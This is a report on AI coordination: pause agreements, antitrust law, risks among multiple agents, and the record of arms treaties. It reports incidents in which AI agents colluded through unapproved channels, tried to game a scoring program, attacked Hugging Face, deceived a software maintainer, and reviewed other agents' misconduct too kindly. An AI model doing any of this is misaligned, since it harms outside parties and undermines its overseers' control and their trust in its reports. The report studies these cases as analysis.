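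The risk of cooperating depends as much on the specific topic as on the research area. Rivals could test models for false or biased statements without revealing military secrets, and software for running tests is safer to share than a computing cluster. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much knowledge leaks in practice, and they left the benefits of each area for later research. Cooperation in a riskier area could still be worthwhile if the benefit were large enough.

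The United States took a similar risk in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Engineers could explain the early devices without revealing how the weapons worked. AI developers can't always share a safety method without also helping the recipient build more capable systems, as the example of human feedback shows.

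### When only one side keeps its promise

An agreement can also harm a country by making it trust a rival too much. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's assurance game, slowing is worth 5 to a country if its rival slows and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival slows and 1 if it races. Suppose the rival has only a 20% chance of slowing, so racing is worth 1.4 on average and slowing 1.0. The two then sign an agreement that leaves the rival's intentions unchanged but leads the country to believe the chance is 60%. The country now expects 3.0 from slowing and 2.2 from racing, so it slows. Because the real chance is still 20%, it gets 1.0 on average instead of the 1.4 it would have got by racing without the agreement.

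Other people may lose too, because a developer that cheats is probably less careful than the one it overtakes. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a June 2026 Anthropic essay on a possible pause. In the essay, Anthropic warned that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. It said it expected to slow down or pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

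How much a party could gain by cheating depends on how far behind it starts. If the United States paused for 90 days and China did not, the 93-day American lead would nearly disappear. In testimony cited in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, put the lead at four to six months, down from 12 to 18.

But a follower might slow down if the leader stopped. Chinese companies have made some of their progress through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and a leader that paused would give them nothing new to copy. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China.

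The parties can limit the damage by slowing in small steps and taking each step only after inspectors confirm that the others have taken the previous one. A party that cheats then gains at most one step before the others respond. But this protects only against cheating that inspectors can find. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

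### What competitors may not agree on

Companies that trust one another may still be unable to lawfully agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output, as illegal whatever the motive. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause as one of these, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

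The table applies Felstead's two 2026 articles to several arrangements.

| What the companies do | Probable treatment under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies do safety research together | Rule of reason |
| Companies share information about cyber threats | Exempt under a 2015 law |
| Each company hires the same auditor, who can order pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
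| Companies promise one another to pause | Possibly illegal whatever the motive |
| Companies obey a law that orders them to pause | Lawful, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more dependable if companies make firm commitments, notify one another of dangerous test results, check compliance and punish those that cheat. Felstead points out that each of these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

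The companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would have had no part in any transaction. Even so, a company would risk years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

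Existing antitrust exemptions help only with milder forms of cooperation. Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers ordinary cyber threats but may not cover most dangers from AI. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and told the agencies that collaboration in AI can increase competition.

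Four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced a broader exemption in July 2026. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let companies share information and jointly delay a model to deal with listed dangers. These include theft by China or Russia, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay and prove that they had acted in good faith and only for this purpose. A court could still stop a delay that was likely to increase the danger. An article in Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely", but it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

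It is unclear how much antitrust law deters cooperation now. Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Companies that want an exemption from the law benefit from describing it as a serious obstacle. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One of them recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition.

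On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. The case may fail because public statements of support are much less definite than a detailed contract. But official guidance would not prevent such suits, because private plaintiffs can sue without government approval.

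### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry obtains rules that serve it better than they serve the public. Safety rules can have this effect through their fixed costs. If every developer must pay $20 million a year for an audit, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million spends 20% and may have to leave the market. An agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies if it prevented smaller ones from catching up.

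Critics made this charge against the pacing proposals of 2026. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

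The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that AI companies have a financial motive for a moratorium. They lose money on each new customer, he writes, and a company that can't stop its customers from switching to rivals can gain by eliminating the competition. He also argues, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), that the companies want protection from China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes nearly the opposite point about money, writing that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was winning the race it wanted to slow. A struggling company and a leading one could both profit from a slowdown, for different reasons.

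Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised a related worry before Amodei published either essay. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he argues that openly available models are critical for security and competition, and considers what would happen if a few companies dominated AI. He was objecting to limits on open models, but the same objection would apply to a pacing agreement that included such limits. Venture capital firms also have an interest in open models, since many of the start-ups they fund build on them.

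A fairly good answer to Sacks's question is that a company that slows down alone loses out while its rivals gain. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed a July 2026 petition describing this pressure, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even under this pressure, OpenAI paused its own training that month after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

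Amodei replied to the wider charge in a post on X, calling it "a false choice" to say that AI must be either in the hands of a few regulated companies or widely distributed. He wrote that many people think of regulation as a limit on corporate power. The November plan gives this reply some support. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. An industry that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override those state laws and shield it from lawsuits.

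The request for an antitrust waiver is more open to suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but still suggest a way to organise safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened the case for a waiver by saying that companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work.

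The companies' motives don't show whether the danger is real. Thompson (2026) thinks, in *Frontier Overhangs*, that the call for pacing may be both sincere and strategically useful to the companies making it. It is more helpful to ask whom a particular rule would burden. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would mostly restrict the leaders, while a costly licence for every developer would fall mostly on everyone else.

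### One mistake shared by everyone

Common standards bring weak developers up to a minimum, but they can also give every developer the same blind spot. Suppose three companies have models with the same hidden fault, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. The companies can each run a separate test, share one test, or run all three tests on every model. If the tests fail independently, the results are:

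| Arrangement | Chance that at least one company misses the fault | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company runs its own test | 49% | 0.8% |
| All use one common test | 20% | 20% |
| Every model takes all three tests | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A common test is safer than separate ones if a single faulty model is enough to cause a disaster, but separate tests are much safer if one company's discovery of a fault would warn the others in time. Running all three tests on every model is best in both cases, so companies can cooperate by pooling their tests instead of replacing them with one. The benefit of pooling would be smaller than in the table, because developers read the same research and use similar methods, so real tests don't fail independently.

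A standard can also stay in use after the knowledge behind it is out of date, since one that many countries have accepted may be slow to change. Bucknall and colleagues warn that politics can weaken the science when governments negotiate protocols. Competition offers some protection, because companies have good reason to look for faults in their rivals' models. The European Union's antitrust chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

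### The debate over a single project

The danger of a shared mistake is greatest if everyone works on one system. Some people want a "CERN for AI", modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Its members would no longer race one another, could do more safety research and could watch one another's work. But no other laboratory would have a comparable system to check its results against, and a spy or saboteur would need to get into only one place.

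A joint project may also fall behind developers outside it. Rival powers including the United States, China and Russia are building the ITER fusion reactor together. It is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies are on track to overtake it. If the same happened to a joint AI project, the race would continue outside it. A shared computing cluster used only for safety research would carry less risk, because it could be useful without leading the field. Its members would still need to prevent one another from using it to build dangerous systems.

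Another proposal would merge only the leading Western projects, probably under the American government. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expected a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but they couldn't tell whether it would speed up or slow down the race with China. The effect on security was also unclear, because a merger would leave the government fewer systems to protect, but the government could help protect several projects without merging them.

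Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. With several projects, each company's customers can go elsewhere, and no company or official controls all of the most advanced systems. A single project would remove those limits, and its leaders might have far more capable AI than anyone who tried to hold them to account. Hadshar and Davidson were very uncertain whether a merger would be good overall, but guessed that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They preferred to work on safeguards that would help whether there was one project or several.

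Barnett and Scher's ratings for lock-in are consistent with this view. An international project might do better because its member governments could check one another, but they could also block one another's decisions in an emergency.

### The cost of delay

A slowdown postpones the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. METR found that the length of software task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a one-year pause would put off about three doublings. If better AI would lead to new medicines, some people would die waiting for them. A sudden stop could also hurt people whose savings depend on share prices, since Axios estimated in July 2026 that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

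Delaying advanced AI postpones its benefits, so a delay is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra safety. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys all its benefits, and people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe to below about 7.2%, and a 90-day delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance to below about 9.3%. These thresholds count only the lost benefits of AI. If the catastrophe would also kill people, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. A delay that brought no extra safety would only postpone the benefits.

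A pause could also end in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the largest training run companies can afford grows fourfold each year, and an agreement freezes the size of runs for two years while factories keep making chips. When the limit ends, the next run could be 16 times as large as the last. Researchers would have missed the chance to study a model trained with four times the computing power, in which a new dangerous behaviour might have appeared in a milder form. Better training methods found during the pause would make the jump larger.

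This is mainly an argument against long pauses that end all at once. On the same assumptions, a 90-day pause would allow a run only about 1.4 times as large as the last. An agreement could also raise the limit in stages, with time for tests at each stage, or slow the growth in computing power. A long pause might make investors less willing to pay for new chips, which would shrink the jump. Continuous pacing largely avoids the problem, as long as developers don't stockpile unused computing power.

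### What good design can reduce

Careful design can help most with shared mistakes and sudden jumps. Companies can keep their own tests while pooling the results, and they can raise a limit gradually. Design can also reduce capability leakage and regulatory capture, but less reliably. Rivals can choose research that reveals little, and lawmakers can aim rules at the largest developers and require that the government know about any joint delay. But a government may misjudge what a rival will learn, and companies will keep lobbying after a rule is in place.

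Other risks come with any agreement that limits development. Members have to forgo some benefits for a time, and if a rival cheats, honest members are exposed until someone notices. Inspectors must learn something about what they inspect. Whoever enforces the limits also needs enough power to stop a developer that wants to continue, and could misuse that power.

Reducing one of these risks can increase another. More frequent inspections give a developer that cheats less time to gain a lead, but they also show inspectors more of a rival's technology. Keeping several independent projects preserves outside checks and spreads power, but it means there are more developers to monitor, and each has more reason to hurry.

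## AI systems acting alone and acting together

AI systems, like their developers, can work alone or together. An agent working alone can do harm because it has the wrong goal, makes a mistake or goes too far in trying to finish its task. Its developer can test that one agent for these faults and can stop it by ending one run. In a group, harm can also come from the way agents affect one another, even if each would have behaved acceptably alone. Tests of single agents don't reveal this, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the number of pairs alone rises from 45 with ten agents to 719,400 with 1,200.

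### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Each may have only part of the relevant information, or they may follow different conventions. Errors can also build up as agents pass work along a chain. If each of ten agents passes on a fact correctly 95% of the time and nobody checks it, the fact reaches the end intact only about 60% of the time.

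In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to single language-model agents and to teams. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which agents could split into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. Errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked without seeing one another's results, but only about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work.

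Conflict arises when agents have competing goals, such as each getting a larger share of a common resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one of their simulations, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each agent chooses its catch every month, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. Starting from a full lake, the agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 14, only 30 tonnes remain, which double to 60, and the same catch the next month empties the lake. Even with the best model, the shared resource survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models may do better, but the incentive to take too much doesn't depend on the model.

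In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another. Suppose two sellers each earn £10 a day at the competitive price and £15 if both charge more. A seller that undercuts the other earns £20 on the first day, but the rival then cuts its price too and both go back to £10. Undercutting gains £5 once and loses £5 on every later day. Two pricing agents that look ahead can therefore keep prices high without exchanging messages.

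Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) observed collusive pricing in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Their GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market and were instructed to seek long-run profit, but not to collude. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, which benefited the sellers at their customers' expense. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. For AI safety, the greater worry is that agents will hide one another's faults.

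The ability to cooperate is useful in some of these cases and harmful in others. Piatti and colleagues found that agents overfished less when they could talk, because they could agree on a limit. Two sellers' agents could use the same ability to agree on a price. A developer therefore can't make agents safe just by making them more or less cooperative. The agents also have to recognise whom to cooperate with, and on what.

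### Why copies of one model fail together

Agents in a group are often copies of one model, so they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens the usual reason for having several reviewers, which is that one may catch an error another misses.

Suppose a reviewing agent misses 10% of dangerous faults. If reviewers' errors are independent, only 0.1% of faults will get past three of them. But if the reviewers are copies of one agent, they may share a blind spot. If half of the faults each one misses fall in that blind spot, every copy misses the same 5% of faults, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. One reviewer still misses 10% in total, but adding reviewers helps much less.

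| Number of reviewers | All miss the fault, independent errors | All miss the fault, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | Almost never | 5.0% |

With the shared blind spot, three copies miss a fault about 50 times as often as three independent reviewers would, and adding seven more copies makes almost no difference to how often they miss it.

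Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies.

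Shared tendencies also change what happens when agents act. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing something dangerous in a certain situation, and 1,000 copies of it face that situation. If the copies decide independently, about ten will do the dangerous thing. If they always make the same choice, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but in the second case a developer that tests all the copies together once will probably see nothing wrong, and the rare failure is a hundred times as large.

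### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and left one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

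According to OpenAI's report, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Between July 11 and 13, they got into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

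Through the message board, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others were doing. On July 11 an agent announced a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack at the time, and more than 90% were by later that day. Many had reasoned that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

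The group could also continue a project after an agent ran short of computing budget. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chance of completing their tasks but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily to volunteer. But one agent that had proposed a risky kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, after reasoning that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

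Wijk and colleagues think even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group of agents did. But they had no comparison with agents working alone, and found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The agents also often failed to coordinate. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name, and some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. On July 4, before the attack, agents overloaded a shared software service with requests until it stopped working, much as the agents in the simulation emptied their lake.

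Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But a false belief spread among them that the scoring program would also read their records to check that they had found the answers in the intended way. This was the group's largest mistake. OpenAI was not running that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it and attacked a real company in the process.

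About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Using mostly one model may be one reason the agents showed so little resistance to the false belief, and it may also have made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and reader were the same model and had similar tasks.

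### How training encouraged the group

OpenAI trains its frontier models to divide work among helper agents through an official communication tool. OpenAI believes the models extended this habit to channels it had not approved. During training, some agents left notes in shared systems, and others found the notes and began to cooperate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but there was a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate. The skill that makes a team of agents useful therefore probably helped hundreds of them act as a bloc against their developer's instructions.

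OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. However, the agents in the incident were running inside the company without those protections.

The company also missed several warnings. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

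Shared blind spots were also a problem when investigators checked what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These reviewers often adopted the attackers' point of view. One failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a harmless change. A second reviewer then suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the action.

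Wijk and colleagues did not catch a reviewer lying, but they couldn't rule it out. They warn that their account may be too kind to the agents or may overstate how well the group worked together. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, so the findings don't extend to the earlier message boards or to the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

### A single agent in a British test

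An agent acting alone can attack strangers. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%).

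Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and turned off some of its safeguards, so this was not an escape.

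It is less clear whether the agent believed its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors in separate simulations.

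| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | Mostly one |
| Target | Hugging Face's internal systems | A public software project and the people who maintain it |
| Result | Agents took private code and internal data | A person rejected the malicious code |
| Response | OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack ended | AISI ended all runs within about an hour of its security alert |

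The two cases had similar causes. In both, agents persisted at hard tasks, some of which were impossible or looked impossible, and the testers had switched off protections that are active in the models customers use. The agents' willingness to break the rules did not come from working in a group.

A group of AI agents gets more attempts than a single agent. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 700 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and one success is enough for all the agents if they share a message board. Copies of a model tend to fail in the same ways, so the real advantage is smaller. One person's refusal ended the most serious attempt in AISI's test, but would have been a weak defence against hundreds of agents trying different routes.

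The difference in outcome still doesn't measure the effect of working as a group, because OpenAI's agents ran mostly on a different model, some had budgets for several days of work, and they chose a different kind of target. Neither investigation made a fair comparison, which would give the same model the same task and total budget, once as a single agent and once as a group that can communicate.

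### Agents that nobody has tested together

AISI set up separate runs for its agents, but they could all reach the same public website. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used them. Agents from different companies can also reach the same public website.

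Companies that develop AI in isolation are poorly placed to prepare for encounters between their models and those of other companies. Suppose six companies each offer three models. The 18 models form 153 pairs. If each company tests only its own models with one another, they cover 18 pairs and leave 135 untested. Even if two companies test each other's models one at a time, they may not learn how those models behave together. For example, one company's agent may treat a message from a stranger as a suggestion, while another's treats it as an instruction.

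After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced more training and testing with several agents, including training to resist manipulation through unverified channels. This could make its agents more careful with strangers. To find out how they behave with a particular rival's agents, OpenAI would need access to that rival's models or joint test results. Without either, the two companies' agents will first work with or against each other while customers are using them.

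## What past treaties show about cooperation and risk

A company or government needs an agreement to get access to a rival's models. AI developers have made few such agreements, but states have signed many treaties with their rivals, including some on weapons that could have destroyed both sides. It is hard to tell whether those treaties reduced the danger, because states choose what to sign and may mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

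### Why keeping a treaty proves little

By the early 1990s, many scholars of international law had concluded that states usually keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't. These scholars blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and they preferred advice and financial help to sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states usually comply but doubted that this made enforcement unnecessary.

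The treaties that exist are not a fair sample of those that states could have made, because states that can't enforce a demanding treaty may sign an easy one and then keep it. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates this selection problem with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt her district's orchestras, which now rehearse 75% less. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts, finds about as many as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

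Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each charge a 100% tariff. As a treaty demands larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each state answers a violation with two periods of high tariffs. A cut of about 37% holds only if the punishment lasts forever, and no deeper cut holds.

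By this measure, some famous arms agreements were shallow. In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at the number they already had or were building, but both could still add missiles on submarines. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The START treaty of 1991 was deeper and cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many it would have kept without the treaty.

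As trade agreements became deeper, states strengthened enforcement. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. This suggests governments thought deeper cuts needed stronger enforcement, though it doesn't prove that the cuts would have failed without it.

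Even a shallow treaty, one that only confirms both countries' existing plans, can reduce danger. In an assurance game, it could remove the fear that makes them race. Wolfsthal (2020) may partly have this in mind when arguing in *Why Arms Control?* that the American-Soviet agreements kept the arms race from getting worse.

### What large studies of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how well treaties work in general. They looked for every study that had quantified a treaty's effects. According to an article the project's leader wrote for Democracy Without Borders, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. They then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

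Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that enforcement could make treaties in other fields more effective. However, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, the review also suggests that successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal.

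The review supports Downs and colleagues' view of enforcement, but it can't show that adding penalties to a security treaty would make it work like a trade treaty. A country that faces an unfair tariff can impose its own, which immediately costs the offender money. A country that catches a rival building a banned weapon has no equally simple response. The review's 224 studies also cover very few of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. And security treaties often aim to prevent something, such as a war, and prevention is hard to measure.

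### How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear technology.

A country that never wanted a bomb has good reason to join the treaty, since it gives up nothing and gains the technology. If only such countries joined, members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Six of 13 earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

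In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from countries' choice to join it. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they used the characteristics they could measure to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year. They then paired members with non-members that looked very similar and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

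The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

The comparison can't account for what governments hide, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Records of secret programmes are also unreliable, and few countries have ever built a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The treaty probably prevented some weapons programmes, though the sixfold difference may overstate its effect.

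### Comparing past agreements

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* names three things that may help an arms agreement last: being able to detect a serious violation, detecting it in good time, and responding to it. The table compares past attempts to control dangerous technologies on similar points and also shows who had to take part.

| Agreement | Who had to join | What others could see | What happened to cheats |
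|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | The United States and the Soviet Union above all | Inspectors would have watched everything from uranium mines onward | The plan called for punishment that no state could veto |
| Nuclear safeguards, from 1970 | Countries able to build a bomb | Declared nuclear plants, but secret ones much less | Some faced sanctions, but North Korea left and built a bomb |
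| American-Soviet arms limits, from 1972 | Two states | Missile silos by satellite, but mobile missiles only with inspectors | The other side complained, and sometimes withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Any country with modern laboratories | Very little, because the treaty has no inspections | The Soviet Union paid almost no price |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries that made or might make ozone-destroying chemicals | The output of a few chemical companies, and gases in the air | Members that fell behind got help, and non-members faced trade bans |

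The Baruch Plan had the most demanding terms and never took effect. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to the inspections and to losing its veto over punishment for violations. It tested its own bomb in 1949. To the Soviet government, the plan meant stopping while its rival was still ahead. China could object to an AI slowdown for the same reason, although a 93-day gap in AI is much easier to accept than having no bomb at all.

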